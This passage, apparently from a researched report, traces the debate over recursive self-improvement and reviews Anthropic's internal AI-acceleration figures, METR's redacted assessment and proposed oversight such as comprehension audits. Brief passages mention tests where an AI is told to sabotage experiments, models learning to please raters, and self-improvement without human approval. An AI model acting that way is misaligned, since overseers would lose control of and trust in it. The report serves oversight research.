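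By 2002 Yudkowsky was working at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* states that the institute aims to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion through research, education and conferences.

### A debate between bloggers

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued in a long series of blog posts about whether AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, a scenario they called "foom". MIRI published the posts in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

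Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools each help improve the others. It keeps the improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson's test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and then led a team that did so for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If any small group could get far ahead of everyone else by improving its own tools, it should have been this one. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders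 and users, and he saw no reason why a small team of AI minds would be an exception.

Yudkowsky replied that the difference was what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson answered that he wasn't sure he understood the concept and didn't see why AIs should build up more of an advantage than human teams with tools.

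People still argue about this today, in terms of bottlenecks and returns to research. In 2008 the audience was mostly the readers of a blog. Hanson reached engineers that year with an article in *IEEE Spectrum*, but he and Yudkowsky held their next debate, in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street. The term "recursive self-improvement" had so little standing that in March 2013 somebody nominated its Wikipedia article for deletion. The editors reached no consensus, according to the article's talk page, *Talk:Recursive self-improvement*.

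### What leading AI researchers wanted to tell the public

While Hanson and Yudkowsky were blogging, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society for AI researchers, was studying the same question. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, convened a panel on long-term AI futures in 2008. AAAI asked the panel to address "the myths and potential realities" of anxieties about the long term. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz, Sebastian Thrun and Andrew Ng, who later co-founded Google Brain. Vinge, Hanson and Yudkowsky are not on the list.

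One of the panel's three subgroups reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion. Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University, reported the results in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The subgroup suggested telling people outside the field that such outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and directing attention towards shorter-term challenges.

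Some members wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to find out how likely its different versions were. That is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with advice to tell everyone that the likelihood is low. Horvitz and Selman also gave no argument against the loop itself. The closest they came was remarking that AI scientists openly called progress in their field somewhat disappointing. The panel had met at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists gathered in 1975 to discuss the dangers of modifying genes. The co-chairs stressed that the biologists had faced an urgent, fast-moving problem, whereas AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress".

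In 2009, prominent AI researchers thought outsiders worried too much about an intelligence explosion, almost the reverse of what specialists say now. Some panellists pointed to a book and a forthcoming film, both called *The Singularity Is Near*, as signs that non-experts felt urgency. Selman later recalled in a talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them too alarmist.

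Six panellists presented the discussions to colleagues in July 2009 at IJCAI, a major international AI conference. A 2012 book on the singularity reprinted the interim report with a comment. The commenter thought that nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness" about it, because more and more people would get involved over time, "mostly for happy reasons". In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Horvitz traces that long-running project back to the panel.

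The panel gave ethical and legal questions to a different subgroup, which discussed, for example, who should be liable when a machine makes a costly decision. Later work on AI's effects on society is similarly divided. People in AI safety, who tend to study how humans might lose control of advanced systems, work largely apart from people in AI ethics, who tend to study harms such as discrimination and surveillance. A researcher can spend a whole career in AI ethics without having to form a view on the intelligence explosion.

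### Books, funders and companies

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought the idea to more readers in 2014 with his book *Superintelligence*. Its publication by Oxford University Press gave the argument an academic respectability that mailing lists could not. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter that summer, and the following year he helped found OpenAI.

Even after Bostrom, most of the discussion took place outside the venues where AI researchers publish. Cunningham collected definitions of RSI and related ideas from 28 works, from Good's paper to June 2026. None appeared at a machine learning conference or in a machine learning journal. Many of the recent ones came out on personal blogs, in newsletters, or on the websites of small research groups such as Forethought and Epoch AI. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, published two of them. Most of those published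 in academic outlets after 2014 are by economists, though this may partly reflect Cunningham's interests as an economist.

The vocabulary also makes the discussion harder for newcomers to follow. Cunningham found that nobody reused most of the terms after they were coined. "PASTA", "ASARA" and "no-human-involved AI R&D" all refer to some version of AI that does research. Someone who learns one of these terms from a blog post won't find the others by searching for it.

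By 2026 some of the best-known writing on the subject came from Anthropic, a frontier AI company. Cunningham's list includes its *When AI builds itself* and a newsletter by Jack Clark, who co-founded the company and co-wrote that piece. By then the audience also included people who could act on the idea.

### Company culture and academic culture

In Field and colleagues' interviews with 25 researchers, all those at frontier companies engaged actively with scenarios of automated AI research and said their colleagues discussed them regularly. One said that leaders talk openly about these worries and "bring them up on their own and encourage us to think about them". That person expected gradual change, so leaders don't seem to encourage only people who hold the approved belief. Another company researcher said that people discuss these scenarios at work even if they don't believe in artificial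 general intelligence.

Academics described a much less welcoming environment. A professor called scepticism "a cultural thing in academia", where people assume that anyone who isn't criticising doesn't know enough. A PhD student said that someone who brings up the intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", although the idea circulates freely in Silicon Valley.

The interviews are weaker evidence that academics stay quiet to protect their grants. A researcher at a frontier company said that academics can't talk about the subject or they'll "lose funding or something." The researcher may well be right, but was describing other people's workplaces, and Field and colleagues give no example of an academic who lost funding this way.

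Academics have reason to be suspicious, because their field has a long record of broken promises. In 1993 Vinge conceded, citing the writer Charles Platt, that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. Peer review probably adds to the suspicion. Reviewers can check whether an experiment supports its conclusion, but they have little to check in a scenario about a machine that doesn't exist yet. That may steer young researchers who need publications away from the subject.

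Recruitment can widen the difference in views between universities and frontier companies without changing anyone's mind. Participants said that "deep believers" often leave universities for these companies. Suppose 10 out of 100 academics take the intelligence explosion seriously and five of them move to a company. The share of believers at the university falls from 10 percent to about 5 percent, and the company gains five believers.

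People who move to AI companies see AI progress from much closer. A former company researcher put the difference down largely to "first-person experience of how fast things have gone". People at the companies remember what models could do two and four years earlier, and the objections others raised then that later proved false. More sceptical participants pointed out that the companies answer to investors rather than reviewers, which gives them an incentive to exaggerate.

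One company researcher found it ironic that academics seem "less clued in" than many politicians and members of the public. If this is true, understanding of the risk doesn't simply decline with distance from AI research. A politician who has met with company staff may have heard the argument more often than a machine learning professor who has been working on other topics.

### Scepticism in China, Germany and Britain

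Field and colleagues also report that scepticism about an intelligence explosion is widespread in China and that attitudes are similar in Germany and Britain. They rightly call these comparisons speculative, since the evidence is a handful of remarks.

The main source on China is a professor at a Chinese university. He said that when he writes about the intelligence explosion on Weibo, a Chinese social network, people don't think it is possible or think it is years away. He described Chinese AI companies as "very application oriented" and interested in making money. But he doesn't share the doubts he described, as he expected companies to remove humans from the research process "by all means". For Europe, Field and colleagues quote one PhD student from a neighbouring discipline, who contrasted the local mood with "Silicon Valley's completely different mindset".

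However, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed a statement in Beijing that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Calling Britain sceptical is also odd, given that Good was British, Bostrom wrote his book at Oxford and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But a few prominent people can care about an idea while most of their colleagues ignore it, as also happens in the United States.

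### Recursive self-improvement reaches the conferences

ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, held a workshop on recursive self-improvement in Rio de Janeiro in April 2026. Field and colleagues place the workshop at ICML, another leading conference, but Neu and Paquette's *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* lists no workshop with recursive self-improvement in its title. At least 60 of the 247 workshop proposals ICML received had some variation of "agentic AI" in their titles.

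The organisers of the ICLR workshop said that recursive self-improvement (RSI) was "no longer a speculative vision" and was becoming "a concrete systems problem". The examples in the workshop's abstract are fairly modest, such as agents that rewrite their own prompts or code, and robots whose software corrects its own controls. *Accepted Papers* lists 110 papers. One is about automated AI research, but others are about giving agents a more efficient memory or having them design better-looking academic presentations.

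Safety was one of the workshop's six themes, and the organisers described it as stability over long periods and the risk that an update makes a system worse. Researchers could take part without discussing an intelligence explosion. RSI had become a respectable research topic partly because the term now covered ordinary engineering, most of which was weakly recursive at best. Some of that engineering has its own academic history. One organiser, Jürgen Schmidhuber, had long worked on self-improving programs, and the workshop's reading list includes his Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself once it can prove that the change is useful.

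The workshop is also some evidence against Chinese indifference. Tencent sponsored it together with Meta, and employees of Tencent and ByteDance helped to organise it. However, they could want self-improving agents and still not expect an intelligence explosion.

### Was the evidence simply too weak?

Reputation and recruitment may hardly matter. AI researchers ignore plenty of ideas, and for decades they had little evidence that AI could automate its own research. In 2009, a researcher who had spent years trying to get a program to recognise everyday objects had good reason to doubt that programs would soon design their successors.

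If weak evidence kept the idea marginal, researchers who see stronger evidence should change their minds and cite it as their reason, wherever they work. If social pressure was the cause, researchers' views should still differ by employer even after they have seen the same evidence.

Selman's recollections fit the evidence explanation well. About five years after the panel, he described a change in sentiment among "a good fraction of AI researchers", who saw progress accelerating dramatically. He attributed the change mainly to machine perception finally starting to work. Universities presumably hired and awarded grants much as before. The timing of the ICLR workshop also fits, since it came after agents could write useful code.

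The difference between companies and universities fits both explanations, because company researchers have a different employer and have also seen more. Former company researchers could help separate the explanations, since they have seen the evidence but no longer have the employer. The four interviewed by Field and colleagues had mixed views on whether there is a clear path to automating AI research, unlike most of those still at the companies. Belief might fade once people leave, or doubters might be more likely to leave, but four people are too few to tell. A better test would be to question the same researchers before and after they join a company.

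The AAAI panel wanted the public to hear that an intelligence explosion was unlikely. A lack of evidence alone doesn't explain that advice, because weak evidence is a reason to say that nobody knows. The people on the mailing lists had no better evidence, and many reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The two groups differed in how far they trusted an argument without experiments behind it, and each spent most of its time with people who shared its standards.

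Salvaggio writes that METR's November 2026 estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up led influential observers to expect RSI sooner. He cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months. Salvaggio is unconvinced, because the benchmarks behind such estimates have answers that a computer can check, and companies train their models for that kind of task. He points to an experiment in which agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they didn't recognise when an approach had failed and they needed to start again.

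These objections are technical, so people who still doubt RSI aren't necessarily afraid of looking foolish. Salvaggio also noted that Anthropic had commissioned METR's report and was about to sell shares to the public, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. The people with the best evidence work for companies that stand to gain if others believe it, so an outsider can discount what they say without being prejudiced against the idea.

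## How much can outsiders see of AI research inside the companies?

Outsiders can test an AI company's products for themselves. If a chatbot invents a court case, anyone with an account can ask the same question and publish the result. Outsiders can test much less of automated AI research, because it happens on the company's own computers, often with models nobody else can use yet, and the records of how well it works are trade secrets.

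Private conversations, including some at the Georgetown workshop, convinced Toner and colleagues that the heavy use of AI inside the companies was real and not just marketing. But the public learns about it almost entirely from what they call "patchy, voluntary releases of information".

A model can also cause trouble before its release. Bodkin and colleagues point out that recent high-profile incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involved models not yet publicly deployed. Rules that take effect only when a company releases a model don't cover the risks of using it for research beforehand.

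People who look only at public models can also misjudge how fast AI is improving. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Their scores make it hard to argue that Claude Mythos was a one-off jump and that the rate of progress hadn't otherwise changed. The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models left that possibility open. When Anthropic released Haiku 5.5, it estimated that its models were improving about 1.7 times as fast as before. Including the newer internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9.

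The gap between internal and public models may widen. A company has a commercial reason to keep its best research system to itself, since rivals who buy access could speed up their own research too. Half of the researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected this, though the paper's abstract gives a higher share.

### The companies' own figures

The figure that companies publish most readily is the share of their code that AI writes. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code. Anthropic's figure is over 80 percent of merged code, meaning code accepted into its shared codebase. This share is a poor measure of how hard the code was to write or who decided what it should do. If Claude writes a thousand lines of routine tests while an engineer writes the ten lines that fix a failing training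 run, Claude has written 99 percent of the code.

Engineers at Anthropic merge about eight times as much code as they did between 2021 and 2025. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

In a July 2026 note, METR (2026) tried to work out what the eightfold increase implies. The same increase in lines of code is compatible with different speedups, depending on how far extra code can replace other research work, such as deciding what to test. Suppose a researcher used to spend half her time coding. If code is a poor replacement for the rest of her work, she will use AI to finish the coding quickly and spend the time she saves on other things. For her code output to still rise eightfold, AI must make her at least 23 times as fast at coding, which then takes up only about a sixth of her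 time. Overall, she gets 2.75 times as much done. But if code can replace nearly everything else, she will code almost all day. That alone nearly doubles her code output, so AI only has to make her 4.2 times as fast at coding.

Anthropic's other results sound more impressive. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76 percent of the company's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This test resembles the popular picture of AI improving AI, but it has a clear goal and a score that a computer can calculate, and research rarely has either. Tom's Hardware also notes that the figures were unaudited and that Anthropic published them days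 after filing to go public.

Anthropic's index of how much work Claude "leads" is meant to measure Claude's responsibility for the work rather than how much of it Claude types. The company borrowed a scale of automation from the research group Epoch AI. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. By this definition, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90 percent of the work.

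When Anthropic published these ratings, it acknowledged that its own models had assigned them. The definition also doesn't specify how closely the person must supervise. Bodkin and colleagues observe that a task still counts as human-supervised if someone approves the result without understanding it.

OpenAI publishes similar measures. In September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the research priorities. OpenAI also reported how often people had to step in. According to the news site Help Net Security, they did so in over half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. This is more informative than the share of code, because it shows where the AI still needs human help. But an intervention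 could mean that the researcher read the code and found a mistake, or only that the program crashed. Neither company has said how high any of these numbers would have to go before it limited its use of AI in research.

### When somebody checks

Anthropic also publishes risk reports assessing the dangers of its own models. In its February 2026 report, it argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but on the basis of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It thought that Anthropic's evidence did not support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and the way they were framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility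 that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully.

According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic shared with the reviewers a non-public supplement containing results from its internal monitoring for signs of accelerating research, and a version of the report that included five passages missing from the public one.

Anthropic acknowledged in its public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in this assessment because models were scoring too well on its most concrete tests for those tests to register further improvement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, said this was more likely too high than too low, and added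 that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

Both "1.97" and "not yet by a factor of 2" can be accurate, but they give readers very different impressions. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

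### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The closest outside look so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their combined effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw internal benchmark scores, data on computing power and headcount, staff surveys, and records of Anthropic's spending on running AI agents. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive to share even with them.

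The evaluators' central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the benchmark index that Cunningham and colleagues also used. They found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The evaluators got results from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable ways of doing the analysis. When they included models from all developers, they got 1.4. They offered two possible explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of its acceleration is an illusion, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

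Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate is partly a judgement by people who have seen confidential data, and Brinsa notes that most, but not all, of the project's staff shared it.

Progress could double for reasons other than AI. The evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of it in October 2026, but considered this very uncertain and thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. On the simplest reading, if progress has doubled and 80 percent of the increase comes from AI, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. If progress is actually only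 1.3 times as fast as before, the same calculation implies that AI has sped it up by about a quarter.

Employees reported much larger gains in informal Slack polls. Those who used the strongest internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait just as long for chips.

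Outside researchers had already objected to smaller claims. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that the fourfold gain in Anthropic's earlier survey, taken literally, would mean the company would be just as well off without AI if its technical employees worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The post describes this as very unlikely.

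Anthropic's staff told the evaluators that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people. On its own, AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon. The evaluators found no evidence that a shortage of ideas, chips or data would stop progress over the next 12 months. They were not confident about this, because they had changed their minds several times about possible obstacles as they received more detail.

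The measurement could be wrong in either direction. Benchmarks tend to use tasks with answers that are easy to check, so a model's score can rise faster than its usefulness. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. But progress could accelerate further as AI takes over more of the research, and an average over the past year would understate that.

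The result surprised some specialists. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. thezvi was surprised mainly that they hadn't expected it, since people inside the companies had been saying for some time that progress was accelerating. But outsiders had few ways to check whether those people were right.

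### Who controlled the evidence?

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, and it redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can see that METR found no major obstacle ahead, but they can't check the analysis behind one of its most consequential findings.

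Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about.

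This is a serious argument for withholding a new training method, but a weaker one for withholding a forecast or an overall estimate, from which a rival would learn much less about what to do. The same redaction can protect both the public and the company's profits, so readers can't tell which reason decided a particular case.

Salvaggio wrote that Anthropic had commissioned METR's report, which could suggest that Anthropic paid for it. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment but did receive free tokens (the units in which companies bill for use of their models), which it used mostly to analyse data. METR discloses in *Featured Research*, on its website, that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it tokens and access.

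METR's more important dependence on AI companies may be its need for access. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect whether companies give it access again. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. Midway through the study, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on that question.

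### Ways to see more

Governments could require companies to report on their automation of research. Toner and colleagues favour better access to this information and note that the first transparency laws for frontier AI do not focus on it. They group the indicators to watch into measures of general capability, benchmarks of AI research skills, and signs of how automation is progressing inside companies. Outsiders can collect the first two for models they can use, but they need the company's cooperation or a law to get the third.

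A law would also have to specify what companies must report. If it had only required Anthropic to say in August whether AI had doubled the speed of its research, the company could have answered "not yet" and left out its central estimate of 1.97. The public would learn more if companies had to report the central estimate, the range around it and the method. Requiring figures for internal models would also help, because the acceleration was hard to see without them.

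Even good indicators don't show when to stop. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues said of possible limits, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the worry about an intelligence explosion. For example, a rule against letting AI write more than 95 percent of a company's code would be easy to enforce, but a company could comply by having its engineers write more code by hand.

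Bodkin and colleagues describe another kind of test, in which a company instructs an AI system to sabotage the company's experiments and sees whether the usual safeguards catch it. The test would show whether the company could detect one of the worst things that might go wrong, which matters however fast research is going, but it wouldn't measure that speed.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and watch research as it happens, would see more. Anthropic committed to them in September, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. McCandlish stressed that METR's study was separate from this commitment but thought it illustrated well why such evaluators are useful. Embedded evaluators could notice when a company changes how it defines a measure, or starts trusting a new model with work that people used to do.

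How much the public learns from outside evaluators depends on the terms of their access. If the company chooses the evaluators, can end their access and can redact what they write, the public gets a better-informed opinion but still has to take it on trust. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and the public still can't see most of its best evidence. A public authority could read the unredacted report, which would let someone outside the company examine the evidence without revealing the methods to rivals. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

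Bodkin and colleagues propose a "comprehension audit", in which independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as a change to how a model is trained, and question the people responsible for it. These people have to explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. The work may consist of hundreds of agent runs, but whoever directed them and accepted the results must answer for all of it. Not everybody has to understand every part, as long as somebody on the team does.

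The auditors would expect the team to have a deep understanding of the work's design, its code and how the team carried it out, and to know the main findings well. They would not expect anyone to explain how a model's internal workings produce its behavior, since nobody can fully do that yet. A team that failed would have to stop developing that work, and the company couldn't release anything that depended on it until the team had corrected the problems. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its permission to release models. Teams could appeal.

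There are signs that people inside the companies understand their own work less well than they used to. An Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. Bodkin and colleagues also cite randomised experiments in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well and, on average, didn't work much faster.

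Comprehension audits address the fear that people will stop understanding their own research, and would expose the empty approval that Conitzer described. Researchers might also be more careful if they knew they could be audited, since people check automated systems more thoroughly when they feel accountable for the outcome.

But a team can understand each of its changes and still fail to foresee their combined effect. The auditors would need to be nearly as expert as the people they question, and few such people work outside the companies. The audits would also slow research down, which is partly their purpose, but this gives a company in a close race a strong reason to refuse them or to demand that its competitors accept them too. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for frontier AI that makes human understanding a condition for continuing development.

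Toner and colleagues warn that new data might not be enough to settle the dispute over an intelligence explosion, because people with different expectations also make different assumptions about how AI research works. The responses to METR's study fit this. Dean Ball and thezvi don't disagree about the 1.9 figure, but thezvi took the doubling as a sign that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, while Ball saw in it almost no evidence of strong recursion. Ball suspects that people specified most of the tasks. Testing this would require measuring how well AI chooses its own research problems, which a benchmark of problems already chosen by people can't do.

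## Why is the risk hard to grasp from everyday experience?

Few people will read METR's report on Anthropic, and most judge AI by what it does for them. In April 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later directed AI at Tesla, argued that this experience misleads them in two ways.

Karpathy thought many people had tried the free version of ChatGPT in the previous year, laughed at its mistakes and judged AI by them. Paying for the best model wouldn't necessarily change their minds, because the newest models have improved most in technical fields such as programming, mathematics and research. Someone who wants advice or help with an email will notice much less progress. A programmer who hands a whole project to a coding agent may watch it finish work that used to take days or weeks. Karpathy thought these two groups were talking past each other, though both were right about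 what they had seen.

One of Karpathy's examples was ChatGPT's voice mode, which fumbled simple questions. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that it ran on a much older and weaker model. People might instead expect the AI they can talk with to be the smartest one. When asked when its knowledge ends, voice mode says April 2024, so anyone who quizzed it when Willison wrote was testing a model about two years out of date.

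### Why AI improves fastest at work that a computer can check

Karpathy attributed the uneven progress partly to reinforcement learning, a method in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the task is to write a program that sorts dates, a computer can score each of thousands of attempts in seconds by running it on twenty test cases, without anyone reading the code. A letter of condolence can't be tested this way, so a company has to pay people to rate the letters or train another model to imitate their ratings. The model being trained may then learn to please the raters instead of writing well.

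His other reason was money. Businesses pay a lot for programming, so AI companies put more of their staff to work on it.

Much of AI research is also programming that can be scored, like Anthropic's test of how much Claude can speed up training code. AI is therefore improving quickly at some of the skills it needs to automate AI research, and most people never ask it to use them. But professionals can be misled too, because they see AI at its best and may assume it is nearly as good at work without automated tests, such as deciding which research question is worth a month of computing time.

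### Who uses the best tools?

Survey data support Karpathy's description of who uses which AI tools. The polling company Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 US adults for Epoch AI in March 2026 and found that about half had not used any AI service in the past week. Of those who had, 9 percent had ever used a system that completes tasks autonomously. This group makes up between 4 and 5 percent of all adults surveyed, though Ipsos didn't ask people who hadn't used AI that week whether they had ever used such a system. On the day they used AI most, 62 percent of the past week's users gave it only one or two quick tasks.

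Technical work was more common, at 37 percent of users, but this included mathematics and data analysis as well as programming, so a student checking her algebra homework would count. Few people used Claude, whose coding agent was one of the two that Karpathy named. In three surveys in March and April, Epoch AI found that 3.0 to 4.4 percent of US adults had used Claude in the past week.

Few people pay for AI themselves. About 3 percent of US households did in February 2026, according to bank data in New England Public Media's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026). Most of those who pay spend about $20 a month, as CBS News reports, and far fewer buy the more expensive "pro" plans. Users of free ChatGPT could send its default model ten messages every five hours, after which they had to use a weaker model.

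In the Ipsos survey, 10 percent of adults had a Microsoft Copilot subscription from an employer or school. But people don't learn much about AI research from using a paid assistant to edit a Word document.

Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* reports that OpenAI's researchers have recently been doubling their use of coding agents roughly every month, measured by what it would cost at the company's public prices. The gap between these researchers and casual users may grow. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in the New England Public Media piece that he expects there will always be a free ChatGPT, but he didn't promise a free version of its likely successor, an agent that acts on its own.

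### Would better tools change people's minds?

These surveys show that few people see what Karpathy's professionals see. None of the pollsters asked about the risk of automated AI research, so the surveys don't show that people overlook it for this reason. Researchers could test this directly by giving a random half of a group a top coding agent and a month of training, and asking everyone before and after whether AI could do AI research.

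Comparing people who already use different tools would be less reliable, because those who already expect a lot from AI may be the ones who buy an agent. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) has a similar problem. It found that 38 percent of employed people on free plans used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58 percent of those who paid for it themselves and 76 percent of those whose employers paid. Epoch AI couldn't tell whether employers encouraged more use by paying or whether heavy users had asked for better tools.

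The available evidence suggests that casual users of AI aren't simply complacent. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup study in which people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future. But wealthy countries differ from poorer ones in many other ways, and a country's average doesn't show whether its heaviest users are the most afraid. Specialists who use AI all day also disagree about the risk. Some of the company researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues doubted that there would be an explosion.

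The Los Angeles Times article *Why some workers are embracing AI while others won't use it* (2026) describes Elizabeth Bloch, a Louisiana lawyer who uses ChatGPT to make her letters more diplomatic. She has also tried AI for legal research, but finds that it makes things up, even when the tool was custom-built for lawyers. Her experience seems to fit Karpathy's point about work that is hard to check better than his point about people who have only seen free chatbots. A computer can check whether a court case exists, but it can't easily check whether the case supports her argument.

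Axios' *Behind the Curtain* draws the same contrast as Karpathy, using two imagined people. One is a manager who uses AI as a search engine and doesn't understand the hype. The other works at Anthropic, watches AI improve all day, and spends evenings and weekends discussing with similar people whether it will cure cancer or destroy humankind. The employee has different friends as well as better tools, so it isn't obvious how much their opinions would change if the two swapped software.

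Using AI, even skillfully, teaches people little about how companies make it. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), a survey of 960 people in the US, concludes that people can be competent users of generative AI and still not know about potentially harmful ways of developing it. That finding concerns AI in general, but it applies to AI automating its own research because a better chatbot looks much the same to its user whether people or other AI systems did most of the research behind it.

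### Why doubling is hard to imagine

Someone who notices how good AI has become may still misjudge how fast it could improve. Psychologists call one common mistake exponential growth bias. People see a quantity that keeps doubling and expect it to grow by roughly the same amount each time. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* quotes a definition of this bias as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively".

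In the classic 1975 experiment, Wagenaar and Sagaria showed psychology students an imaginary pollution index that rose from 3 in 1970 to 7, 20, 55 and then 148 in 1974. They asked the students to predict the index for 1979 by intuition. The index was multiplying by about 2.7 every year, so the correct answer was about 22,000.

Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) modeled people's answers in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. In their model, people continue the series as though it multiplied by a constant but much smaller factor, roughly the true factor raised to a power below 0.2. With a power of 0.2, the factor falls from 2.7 to 1.22, and the predicted index reaches only about 400 by 1979. Showing people more of the series didn't help. People did much better with falling series, as Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) found in *Inverse statistics and misperception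 of exponential growth*.

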